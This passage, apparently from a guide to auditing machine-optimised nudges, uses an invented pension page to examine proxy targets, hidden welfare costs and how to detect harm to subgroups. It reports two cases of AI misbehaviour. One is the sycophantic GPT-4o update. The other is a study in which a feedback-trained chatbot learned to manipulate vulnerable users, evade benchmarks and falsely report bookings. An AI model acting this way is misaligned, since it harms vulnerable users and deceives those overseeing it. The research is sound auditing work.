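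Suppose the agency plans to let the software redesign the withdrawal form as well. Making withdrawal harder, for example by hiding the form, would improve the software's score if its target is enrolments minus withdrawals, but not if its target is enrolments alone. Subtracting withdrawals would therefore make the target more dangerous once the software controlled the form, even though it sounds more considerate of workers. The agency could not have discovered this danger from measurements of the current page.

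Skalse and Abate show that nobody can guarantee that a reward inferred under one set of conditions will predict behaviour under every other. The auditor should therefore list all the targets that the tests have not ruled out and work out what each would lead the software to do with the new form. If any of them would lead it to obstruct withdrawals, the agency has good reason not to let the software control the form.

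A target of higher enrolment alone does not show that anyone was harmed, because a page can also raise enrolment by being clearer. Even a withdrawal is ambiguous, since a worker may withdraw because they regret joining or because they have lost a job and need the money.

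## What the target leaves out

The tests on the pension software suggest that its target is completed enrolments. That target does not reward the software for keeping workers out of debt or showing them the fees in good time. If something the target omits competes with enrolments for space, attention or time, the software will tend to sacrifice it, so its effect on debt and fees may be harmful rather than neutral.

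### Trading away an omitted value

A phone screen has room for only a few lines above the button, so each line about fees takes the place of one that could encourage enrolment. If explaining the fees doesn't count toward the target, the software will replace lines of the explanation for even a tiny gain in enrolment, until none are left.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. They describe the world by *L* attributes, which are the things a person cares about, and assume the following:

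- The person's utility, or welfare, rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so that once the system reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The target counts only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and rises with each of those.
- The system keeps going until the target is as high as it can get.

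If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a counted attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to show that the person ends up worse off. First, moving the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less welfare for the resources it uses. Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. Then, for any level of welfare, there is a minimum so low that the system will eventually push the person below that level, whichever attributes the designer chose to count.

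In an invented example with two attributes, a worker spends 100 seconds on a savings page, *x* seconds on reasons to join and *y* seconds on the costs. Her welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so the first few seconds on either topic help her most, but the software's target is *x* alone.

| Seconds on reasons to join (the target) | Seconds on costs | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
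| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Up to 50 seconds, the target and the worker's welfare rise together, so an auditor who measured welfare only in the early weeks would conclude that the software was helping. The worker's welfare doesn't fall below its starting point until after 80 seconds, and the last five seconds reduce it more than the fifteen before them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their own example, a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, but they count only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total utility grows at first, levels off and then drops. It eventually drops whichever two of the four attributes they count.

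### When the result fails

An omitted value can fall to its minimum without doing much harm. Suppose the worker cares less about the costs, so that her welfare is √*x* + 0.2√*y*. The software still cuts the time on costs to zero, but her welfare rises from 6.3 to 10.0, close to the maximum of 10.2.

The result also does not hold when the omitted value rises with the counted one, as when clearer wording raises both enrolment and understanding. An auditor can check whether workers better understand the pages that get more enrolments.

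That pattern may not last as the score climbs, however. Goodhart's law is the observation that pursuing a proxy can lead to bad outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the real goal as *G* = *M* + *ξ*, where *M* is the proxy and *ξ* the discrepancy between them, and works out what happens to *G* as *M* becomes very high. The correlation between the two can fade while the goal still reaches its maximum (the benign case), or the goal can fall to its minimum (the strong case). A correlation is therefore only a first check, and the auditor should also measure welfare directly on the highest-scoring pages.

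Real software may stop well short of the extreme. The pension system can move the fee notice but cannot delete it, and it chooses from a finite list of pages. But a short list limits the damage only if it contains nothing very bad. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction with four settings, one of which causes a crash. A system that rates the other three exactly as people do but rates the crash highest will choose the crash. The paper proves that when people regard no option as perfect, one wrong rating can be enough to produce the worst choice. The charity's software could rate 359 of its 360 possible donation pages correctly and still pick the most harmful one.

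A target can do harm even if it counts every attribute. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximising a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only targets that leave attributes out, although a target can also include all of them in too simple a form. Cross and colleagues show that such a target can still do harm if it trades the attributes off at the wrong rate. If the savings page's software earned 1 point for each second on reasons to join and 0.9 for each second on costs, it would still end with all 100 seconds on reasons, because each extra second would earn the same points even as its benefit to the worker shrank. The proofs establish that harmful targets of this kind exist but, as Cross and colleagues note, do not show how often one would arise.

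Operators also reward steps toward the outcome they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which even a small reward for an intermediate step leads a system to stay at that step. A debt-advice app, for example, might score 1 point for each weekly conversation and 20 when a user clears the debt and leaves. A user who does so after ten weeks earns the app 30 points, while one who is still in debt and still talking to it after a year earns it 52.

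### Clicks as evidence of what people want

Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences". In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues argue that designers wrongly treat these as the preferences people would hold on reflection, and as a guide to what will make people better off. This would count against an operator's claim that its target leaves out very little because people know their own interests and show them by what they choose.

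One of their examples is retirement saving. People save more when the deductions come from future pay rises than from present income. An algorithm trained on data from the first arrangement would infer that people want to save a lot, while one trained on the second would infer that they want to save little. The people may be the same, so the data partly reflect the form they filled in. The same is true of data from workers who keep the pre-selected amount on the pension page.

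Behavioural data also leave out people's wish to choose differently. Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones, but the streaming data record only what they watched. Habit can also make behaviour a poor record of what people want. When researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, the users spent 22% less time on the site afterwards and reported greater well-being. Morewedge and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the earlier use was habitual. The explanation is plausible, though four weeks away may also have led people to find other ways of keeping in touch.

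Asking people what they want cannot fully replace observing what they do. Morewedge and colleagues point out that people often cannot explain how they made an intuitive choice, and that behaviour can reveal preferences nobody knew about. The pension auditor should investigate any gap between what workers chose and what they say they wanted, without assuming that either is correct.

Even if every choice benefited the person who made it, counting choices would leave out how large each benefit was and who received it. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a hypothetical school that gives extra help to the students it predicts will pass an exam if they get it. This raises the number of passes, but the school's model counts every pass equally, even though passing may matter far more to some students than to others.

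### Values that targets often omit

People often come to regret a choice after the software has stopped measuring its results. Public agencies in Britain and Singapore have used nudges to get more people to pay bills on time. *The Hidden Costs of Behavioural Interventions* (2017), an article in *Ethos* from Singapore's Civil Service College, accepts that this benefits people who had simply forgotten, because they avoid late penalties. But people who cannot afford the bill may borrow at high cost to pay it when they could have asked for financial assistance. The agency records an on-time payment in either case. The article does not estimate how many people borrow in this way.

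People who receive a message spend their own time and effort on it, so the sender's figures rarely include that burden. If 240,000 people each spend 30 seconds reading and dismissing a reminder, they lose 2,000 hours in total. Each agency counts responses to its own messages, while all the agencies draw on the same people's attention. Ethos calls the result a "cognitive tax" and suggests that a barrage of nudges may gradually wear down people's ability to plan, though that effect is speculative, unlike the lost time.

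A target that measures only outcomes counts people who understood a choice the same as people who never noticed it. Singapore presumes that adults consent to donate their organs unless they opt out, and fewer than 3% have done so. Yet in a 2014 survey of people aged 30 to 60, only 60% were willing to donate. The figures come from different years and groups, and some of the remaining 40% may have been undecided, but many people seem to have been registered as donors without having decided to be.

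Each new fact about a person can improve a personalised system's predictions and raise its score, but the score does not account for the loss of privacy. For example, advertisers can use detailed phone location data to reach shoppers who are close to a store, and those shoppers buy more. A system scored on purchases would count the extra sales but not any discomfort the shoppers feel at being tracked.

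Trust in an institution is easy to overuse because many services share it. Ethos observes that official messages are harder to ignore than advertising. Suppose a tax office's software starts putting the subject line "Final notice" on routine letters because it gets more people to open them. The office's score goes up this month. Next year, people who have learned that a "final notice" is usually routine may ignore a real one, and the harm may fall on another department.

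Some nudges work by making people feel bad. Opower's reports reduce energy use by comparing a household's consumption with its neighbours'. But according to research that Ethos cites, the distress of people who dislike the comparison cancels out half of the gain to society. Researchers can estimate this loss by asking what people would pay to receive or avoid the reports, but energy meters don't measure it.

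A nudge may also harm people who never saw it. In Taiwan, priority seats on public transport are meant to encourage consideration for passengers who need them. Bystanders have bullied people in these seats merely for looking able-bodied, and in late 2016 the government received a petition to remove the seats. If the target were the number of passengers who give up a priority seat, those bullied into giving one up would count as successes.

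Only some of these values conflict with enrolment on the pension page. The new page saves workers time, so it reduces their effort while raising enrolment. Their understanding of the fees is more likely to suffer, because the software gained enrolments by moving the notice that explains the fees. The auditor should look most closely at the values that the system can sacrifice to raise its score.

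### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had relied on the same kind of user measurements that guide machine-learned nudges, although the update changed a product rather than a single page.

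OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the change came about. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which are ratings that make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The target therefore still included honesty, but the wrong weights were enough to cause the problem, as in Cross and colleagues' model.

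Before the launch, OpenAI ran A/B tests with a small number of users, comparing their button presses, their preferences between pairs of answers and how they used the product. The users seemed to like the new version. Citing four employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users were also more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the good test results. It went with the test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

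The tests showed that people liked the answers, but did not measure whether the answers were good for them. OpenAI says that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user who is angry with a colleague may well press thumbs-up on a reply that takes his side, and the company's data will not include the quarrel that follows. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites earlier evidence that approval favours flattery. In 2023 research by Anthropic, a rival company, models of human preferences often scored convincing flattery above more accurate answers.

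Daily return is no better a measure of welfare. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest chatbot users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use the chatbot more, so this does not prove that heavy use harms them. But a rise in return visits could come from the people doing worst.

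The harm from this one update is hard to isolate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. But the cases cover more than one version, and the April update was in use for only a few days. OpenAI then restored the March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has this problem and no company has an easy fix.

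OpenAI's staff at least heard the testers' doubts before deciding to launch the model. Software that picked the winner from the A/B test results alone would have launched the same model without considering anyone's doubts.

### Messages at an unemployment agency

In August and September 2016, researchers working with an unemployment agency in a US state tested whether pop-up messages would make benefit claims more honest. Claimants have to say each week whether they have worked, because earnings reduce the benefit. Over three weeks, 9,833 people made 22,457 claims. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a control group that saw no message or to one of several messages, which appeared each time the person reported having no earnings. One message said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported accurately. Others mentioned the agency's checks, the penalties for fraud or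 the effect of false claims on other unemployed people, or just reminded claimants to report their earnings.

A machine-learning algorithm also gave every claim a risk score from 1 to 100, based on factors such as the claimant's employment history and behaviour on the website. People in the message groups saw their message whatever their score, and the algorithm did not write the messages. The researchers compared the results by score afterwards. The experiment therefore tests what an agency could achieve by sending messages only to claimants with high scores.

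Across all claimants, the share who disclosed work was about half a percentage point higher in the message groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among claimants whose claims scored 80 or more, 7.07% of those in the message groups disclosed work, compared with 3.52% of those in the control group. The researchers found no reliable effect at lower scores. They estimate that the messages led high-risk claimants to disclose an extra $23,011 in earnings over the three weeks, or up to $400,000 over a year if people did not get used to the messages.

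The outcomes were whether claimants reported working and how much they reported earning. The agency had done too few full audits to check these reports. Random assignment gives good reason to think the messages caused the extra disclosures, and most of these were probably truthful, though some confused claimants may have reported money that did not count. The messages may also have protected people, because claimants who hide earnings can face repayment and penalties later. But neither outcome measures stress, understanding, or whether those entitled to benefits kept claiming them.

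The messages could plausibly have deterred eligible claimants. In the high-risk group, about 93% of claims with a message still reported no work. Some of those claimants were hiding earnings, but many were probably telling the truth and saw a message every week that questioned their answer. A person who is unsure of the rules and has just read about penalties for fraud might decide that the claim isn't worth the risk. The agency keeps the details of its algorithm confidential to keep people from gaming it, so an honest claimant cannot find out why their score is high.

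Deterrence of this kind would make the results look better. In 1,000 high-risk claims, about 35 claimants disclose work and 965 do not. If a tenth of the 965 gave up, the disclosure rate would rise from 3.5% to 3.9% without anyone becoming more honest. More than half of them would have to give up to produce the whole increase to 7.07%, so deterrence is very unlikely to explain the main result. It could still have affected a smaller number of people without showing up in the disclosure rate. The agency could check this by comparing its own records of how many people in each group claimed again the following week, and how many of those who stopped had found a job.

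## Measuring whether people are better off, and who loses

The unemployment agency's messages could have driven away a few honest claimants while the average result improved. Averages can also hide such losses when an auditor measures welfare directly. A nudge can bring the average choice closer to what suits people while pushing some of them into worse choices, so the auditor needs to know whose choices the nudge changed as well as by how much.

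### A formula for the cost of mistakes

Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, model a person who is deciding whether to buy something at a price *p*. The product is worth *v* to her. She misjudges it by *γ*, her bias, which is the gap between what she would pay and what the product is worth to her. A nudge changes what she would pay by *τ*. She buys if

*v* + *γ* + *τ* > *p*

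Suppose a snack costs £5 and is worth £4 to a shopper, but she overrates it by £2. She would pay up to £6, so she buys it and loses £1. A warning label that lowers the most she would pay by £1.50, to £4.50, prevents the mistake. But the same label can harm a man with no bias who values the snack at £6. If it also lowers the most he would pay to £4.50, he misses a purchase that would have gained him £1.

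The loss from such mistakes is easiest to calculate when the price is fixed, the purchase affects nobody else, and people neither like nor dislike seeing the label. Let *d* = *γ* + *τ* be the distortion that remains after the nudge.

1. If *d* is zero, people buy exactly when the product is worth more than its price, and nobody loses.
2. If *d* is positive, people buy by mistake when the product's value to them is below the price by less than *d*. If values are spread evenly, these people lose *d*/2 each on average.
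3. If a share *f* of people falls within each £1 of value, the share who make the mistake is *f* × *d*.
4. The average loss is therefore *f* × *d* × *d*/2, or ½*fd*².

A negative *d* gives the same result, except that people mistakenly refuse to buy. When people's biases differ, the average loss is ½*f* times the average of (*γ* + *τ*)². The loss grows with the square of the distortion because a person with twice the distortion is twice as likely to make a mistake and loses twice as much on average when she does.

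In an invented example, half of a shop's customers overvalue a drink by £4 and the other half value it correctly. The table compares two labels, each of which influences only one half of the customers.

| | Distortion in the biased half | Distortion in the unbiased half | Average distortion | Average square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Label that moves the unbiased half by −2 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 10 |
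| Label that moves the biased half by −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Both labels halve the average distortion and, if values are spread evenly, reduce sales by the same amount, so an A/B test that counts sales can't distinguish them. But the first label increases the loss by a quarter, while the second reduces it by three-quarters. Allcott and colleagues think the first pattern is plausible, because people who pay no attention to their health may also ignore health labels, while "health nuts" may overreact to them.

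The average squared distortion is the square of the average distortion plus the variance, which measures how much distortions differ between people. It is 4 + 4 = 8 without a label and 1 + 9 = 10 with the first label. That label brings the average distortion closer to zero but makes people's distortions more unequal.

A nudge can also help people without changing sales. Suppose two-thirds of customers overrate a product by £4 and one-third underrate it by £4. A nudge that gives them precise information lowers what the first group would pay by £2 and raises what the second would pay by £4. The average change is zero, but customers' average squared error in valuing the product falls from 16 to about 2.7. Software that scored nudges only by their effect on sales would have no reason to keep this one.

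### Car labels and drink labels

Allcott and colleagues ran two online experiments to measure people's biases and their responses to labels. In April 2021, 1,267 American car owners imagined leasing either a car that did 23 miles per gallon or a similar one that did 30. They reported how far they drove, what they paid for petrol, and how much they would pay for each car if petrol were free. From these answers, the researchers calculated what each car was worth to each person after paying for petrol. They then asked people to choose between the cars at various prices, and counted any departure from the calculated value as bias.

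For example, if petrol were free, a driver might value the less efficient of two cars at $100 a year more than the other, but its petrol costs her $300 a year more. It is then worth $200 a year less to her than the other car. If she chooses as though it were worth only $50 a year less, her bias towards it is $150 a year. Participants earned between $1 and $10, depending on how well one of their choices served the values they had reported.

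They then chose again, most of them with one of four fuel labels on the screen and a control group without a label. People's answers vary a little between rounds anyway, so the researchers used the control group to separate this ordinary variation from differences in how people responded to the labels.

In the drinks experiment, in autumn 2021, 2,619 participants chose between 12-packs of sugary and sugar-free drinks. About a fifth of them received a drink they had chosen. The labels were an enlarged table of nutrition facts, a warning in the shape of a stop sign, and a graphic warning. There was no objective measure of bias this time, so the researchers estimated it from a 28-question nutrition quiz and from how much people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should. Their benchmark was someone who knew as much as a nutritionist and had no problem with self-control.

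The table combines the results for all the labels in each experiment. Total surplus is the gain to buyers, sellers and the government together, minus harm to others, such as climate damage or shared health costs.

| | Cars ($ per car per year) | Drinks ($ per 12-pack) |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias towards the thirstier car or sugary drink | 135 | 2.56 |
| Average harm to others | 50 | 1.22 |
| Average effect of the labels on what people would pay | −59 | −0.43 |
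| Standard deviation of that effect | 174 | 0.86 |
| Change in total surplus without a tax | −0.07 | +0.11 |
| The same, if the labels had affected everyone equally | +4.36 | +0.18 |
| Change in total surplus with the best possible tax | −4.43 | −0.07 |

Both kinds of label reduced average demand for the worse product, so an ordinary evaluation would count both as successes. But their effects varied greatly from person to person. If the effects follow a bell curve, as the paper assumes, the fuel labels made more than a third of people willing to pay more for the less fuel-efficient car. The effects also had no clear relation to people's bias, so they mostly added noise to choices, which cancelled out the benefit of the lower average demand.

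The drink labels were "adversely targeted", meaning they had less effect on people with more bias. The clearest example is the graphic warning, which had the largest average effect of the three labels. Its effect on people who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks was a little over a third as large as its effect on everyone else. The researchers estimate that it increased surplus less than the nutrition facts label did, but the estimates for individual labels are too imprecise to rank them with confidence.

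The last row of the table is lower because a tax can correct the average distortion without a label. In the invented shop, a £2 tax that raises the drink's price by £2 leaves half the customers with a distortion of 2 and half with −2, so the average squared distortion is 4. With the label that moves only the unbiased half, the best tax is £1, which leaves distortions of 3 and −3 and an average square of 9. Once a well-chosen tax is in place, a label improves choices only if it makes people's distortions more equal.

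The average also stops mattering when supply is fixed. If a college has 100 places on a course and sets the fee so that exactly 100 people want one, a nudge that makes applicants keener raises the fee but adds no places. The nudge can improve welfare only by changing who gets the places. In a private market, total surplus includes sellers' profits, which may not count under the auditor's chosen standard of harm.

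Allcott and colleagues do not expect their exact figures to apply elsewhere. The car leases were imaginary, the drinks experiment relied on strong assumptions to estimate bias, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The loss of $0.07 a year from fuel labels is too small and uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers are more confident that differences between people matter, because distractions in a real shop would probably make responses vary even more.

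### Whether nudges usually correct mistakes

A much larger collection of evidence looks more favourable to nudges. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) gathers 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes in the markets for electricity, water, cigarettes, alcohol and flu vaccines. It expresses the size of a nudge's effect as the price change that would have produced the same effect. Electricity nudges cut consumption by 4.75% on average, and a 1% price rise cuts it by 0.45%, so the average electricity nudge reduces consumption as much as a price rise of about 11%.

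They also estimate that the nudges produce between $2 (electricity) and $62 (flu vaccination) of welfare for every dollar they cost the government. Nudges changed behaviour more cheaply than taxes or subsidies in all five markets, but in four of them, taxes or subsidies could produce larger total gains in welfare. Behaviour change per dollar was therefore a poor guide to which policy could do the most good.

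These welfare figures depend on an assumption about what nudges do. In their main analysis, List and colleagues assume that nudges reduce mistakes, for instance by reminding people who had forgotten to get a flu jab, so they count a larger response as a larger correction. They also try weaker assumptions, which change the size of the gains but not the ranking of nudges against price measures. Allcott and colleagues objected to a 2023 paper by List and the same three colleagues because it assumed that a nudge removes the same proportion of everyone's bias, which the car and drink labels did not do.

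The assumption is reasonable for a vaccination reminder, since most people who respond to one probably meant to get vaccinated. It is much harder to defend for a feature that software chose only because people responded to it. Under this assumption, every worker who enrolled on the pension page without seeing the fee notice would be counted as someone whose mistake the new layout had corrected. The auditor therefore has to find out whether this particular nudge reduced mistakes, and cannot infer it from an average over other nudges.

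### Other ways to measure a gain

Auditors rarely have a measure of each person's bias, but they can get at welfare in other ways.

One method is to ask what people would pay to receive or avoid the nudge itself, which captures feelings that records of behaviour omit. *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (Allcott and Kessler, 2019) found that energy reports like Opower's increased welfare, but that the usual methods of evaluation overstated the gain because they ignored significant costs to the people who received the reports. In the drinks experiment, participants said they would pay an average of $2 to have the nutrition facts on a 12-pack, and about $1 to avoid the graphic warning. Including those feelings would turn the graphic warning's small estimated gain into a large loss.

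People can put a price only on something they know about. A worker who never knew the pension page had a fee notice cannot say what seeing it sooner would have been worth to her. Poorer people may also offer less to avoid a nudge even when it hurts them badly, so a low offer does not prove that the harm is small.

Comparing people's choices with those they make when well informed avoids the first problem. The pension auditor could randomly offer some workers a session with an adviser who explains the fees and compares them with the cost of the workers' own loans. If far fewer indebted workers enrol after a session than after seeing the page alone, the page is probably leading some of them into a mistake. Several economists have proposed judging a nudge by whether it brings choices closer to the ones people make when well informed. In the simple case, this means checking whether the average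 of (*γ* + *τ*)² falls. The result depends on the quality of the advice, which the adviser's own opinions about saving may bias.

Later reversals, such as refunds and withdrawals, are easier to collect because the operator usually records them already. But a nudge can change how willing people are to reverse a choice. In *The Smart Green Nudge*, von Zahn, Bauer and colleagues (2022) tested a message about the environmental cost of returning clothes, which customers of a German fashion retailer's online shop saw when they opened their shopping basket. After they paid, the shop asked them in a second message how committed they were to returning less. Among 49,600 buyers, the value of returned goods was 3.8% lower in the group that saw the messages, and the retailer's profit was 8.7% higher.

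Some customers may have chosen more carefully and been happier with their clothes, while others may have kept a coat that did not fit because they felt guilty about returning it. The first outcome is good for customers and the second is bad, but the retailer cannot tell them apart from returns and profit. It could have asked a random sample of customers a month later whether they would still choose to buy each item they had kept.

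Surveys can show what the records don't, such as whether workers understood the fees or lost sleep over money. Apart from the risk that the nudge has shaped people's opinions, their main weakness is that many people don't answer. If workers in financial trouble are less likely to reply, the survey will make the page look better than it is. The auditor can check for this by comparing loans and missed payments among the people who replied with the same records for everyone who received the survey.

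### Gains and losses on the pension page

In the invented pension case, the auditor divides visitors into two groups. Under-savers make up 60% of them and gain an average of £300 a year by enrolling. The other 40% have costly debts and lose an average of £400 a year by enrolling, because they would do better to pay off their loans first. The auditor estimated these averages under the standard written down at the start. People who do not enrol neither gain nor lose.

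| Version of the page | Under-savers who enrol | Indebted workers who enrol | Completion rate | Average yearly gain per visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old page | 50% | 25% | 40.0% | £50.00 |
| Amount pre-selected only | 56% | 27% | 44.4% | £57.60 |
| Notice moved only | 48% | 46% | 47.2% | £12.80 |
| Both changes | 52% | 52% | 52.0% | £10.40 |

For the old page, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.50 × £300 − 0.4 × 0.25 × £400 = £90 − £40 = £50. The page the software picks has the highest completion rate and the lowest average gain. It brings in 120 more enrolments per 1,000 visitors than the old page, but 108 are from workers with costly debts and only 12 are from under-savers.

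The right comparison is with the old page, and the new page leaves the average visitor £39.60 a year worse off. An agency that compared the new page with having no scheme could still truthfully report a benefit, because the page produces an average gain of £10.40 on that comparison.

The effect of pre-selecting an amount depends on where the notice is. With the notice above the button, pre-selection adds £7.60 per visitor, because it mainly brings in under-savers. With the notice below, it takes away £2.40 per visitor, because it brings in many indebted workers who have not read the advice about loans. Moving the notice below the button costs £37.20 per visitor when the field is empty and £47.20 when an amount is pre-selected. The move also puts off a few under-savers, perhaps because a clear statement of the fees had reassured them.

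The £300 and £400 estimates could be well off and the new page would still be worse than the old one. It enrols nine extra indebted workers for every extra under-saver, so it is worse unless an indebted worker loses less than a ninth of what an under-saver gains, which is about £33 a year if the gain is £300.

The case for pre-selection alone is weaker. The table leaves out any change in how much people save. Of every 1,000 visitors, 400 would have enrolled anyway. If the suggested amount left them just £19 a year worse off on average, the benefit of £7.60 per visitor would disappear. The auditor needs the contribution records to check this.

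An average can also hide how the gains are shared. Compared with the old page, the new one leaves under-savers £6 a year better off on average and indebted workers £108 worse off. The page with only the pre-selected amount has the highest average gain, but it still costs indebted workers an average of £8. An auditor who promised to report on this group separately must include that loss, and the agency must decide whether it is acceptable.

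### Looking for the people who lose

The auditor should group people by something that was true before they saw the page, such as whether they already had an expensive loan. Grouping them by what they did afterwards can hide the harm. Indebted workers who enrolled lost an average of £400 with both the old page and the new one, so comparing only those who enrolled would show no difference. The new page does more harm because it leads twice as many indebted workers to enrol.

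The study of clothing returns runs a similar risk, because it compares only customers who bought something. The first message appeared before they paid, so it could have affected who bought. The group that saw it had slightly more buyers (25,281 against 24,319), though the groups may have been slightly uneven to begin with.

Evidence from other settings can suggest which groups to examine. Poorer and less educated Swiss households were more likely to have the traits associated with keeping the electricity default. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz's *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) reported that mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, and that less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to them. An auditor of a sign-up page therefore has good reason to compare results by education. A group that is easier to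 steer can also gain more from a good default, so the auditor should measure whether the group is helped or harmed instead of assuming either.

Testing many groups carries the same risk of false positives as checking many measures. If an auditor tests 20 separate groups at the usual 5% threshold, a nudge that harms nobody has about a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The auditor can reduce this risk by choosing a few groups in advance, requiring stronger evidence when there are many, or checking a surprising result on new data.

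One result from the German retailer needs this kind of check. In Middle Franconia, the value of returns was about 45% higher among customers who saw the messages, which von Zahn and colleagues treat as a sign that the nudge backfired there. But this result involves only 996 buyers and met a lenient threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten. The researchers divided Germany into 96 regions. If the nudge had no effect and someone tested every region at that threshold, about ten would pass by chance, and in roughly half of those the nudge would appear to have increased returns. The researchers report similar differences when they divide customers in other ways, so the nudge may well affect people differently, but the regional result is weak evidence that it backfired in Middle Franconia.

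Auditors can also miss real harm because they have too few people. A common approximation for the number needed in each arm of an experiment is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome across the two arms, and *δ* is the difference the auditor wants to detect. With that many people, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% threshold. Suppose a page raises the share of workers who miss a loan payment from 8% to 10%. Then *p* is 0.09, *δ* is 0.02, and the auditor needs about 3,300 people in each arm. If the auditor is testing 20 groups and must make the threshold 20 times stricter, each arm needs about 6,100.

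If the page affects only 2% of users, and the auditor can tell who they are, the auditor needs about 164,000 users in each arm to include 3,300 of them. If the auditor can't identify them, the harm shows up only as a rise in the overall rate from 8% to 8.04%, which would take more than seven million users in each arm to detect. When the auditor can identify people in the vulnerable group, recruiting them directly requires far fewer people.

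Large effects are easier to detect. On the pension page, the share of indebted workers who enrol rises from 25% to 52%. By the same formula, detecting this rise would take about 52 indebted workers on each page, or roughly 130 visitors of all kinds. The agency has far more visitors than that, but it doesn't record their debts.

A finding of "no significant harm" from a small group should carry little weight. With 100 vulnerable people in each arm of a trial, an auditor would have less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting a rise in missed payments from 8% to 10%. The audit report should state how large a harm the data could have missed.

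### A chatbot that singled out 2% of its users

Personalised software can concentrate harm in a small group because it learns to treat that group differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this with simulated users. They started with a small language model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, simulated users talked to the model and rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what users liked.

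In one setting, people brought problems such as a temptation to use drugs to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. The researchers made 2% of the users "gameable", meaning they approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful wish. These users' background notes hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% were independent and did not reward bad advice. To score well with both groups, the model had to learn to tell them apart. After training, it encouraged the gameable users' harmful wishes and gave everyone else suitable advice, even without an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

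Standard public benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy did not detect the change. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original, because the benchmarks use general questions that lack the cues it had learned to respond to. An auditor reading a random sample of conversations could easily miss the change too. In a sample of 100, there is a 13% chance that no conversation involves a gameable user, and otherwise usually only a few do.

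The researchers tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a setting where users wanted to book tickets and the booking tool failed, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of the trip instead, which is harder to recognise as a trick.

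No real people took part, and the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation if some users reward it, but it does not show how many real users do. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that at least a small minority would. They also point to a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the real people who evaluated their answers. Those evaluators were not users with personal histories, so the study did not test whether a model can pick out vulnerable users.

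An auditor can look for targeting by giving the system pairs of test users who differ in only one trait. Williams and colleagues did this with two nearly identical users, one gullible and one independent, and got very different replies from the same model. On the pension page, the auditor could vary only a test visitor's signs of debt and check where the fee notice appears.

### Aiming a nudge at the people it helps

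Treating people differently can also prevent harm. If a nudge helps some people and hurts others, the operator could show it only to those it helps. von Zahn and colleagues tried a version of this with the message about clothing returns. They trained a causal forest, a machine-learning method that predicts how much a treatment will change an outcome for a person with given characteristics. The training data included the contents of the basket, the customer's browser and internet provider, and public statistics about the area.

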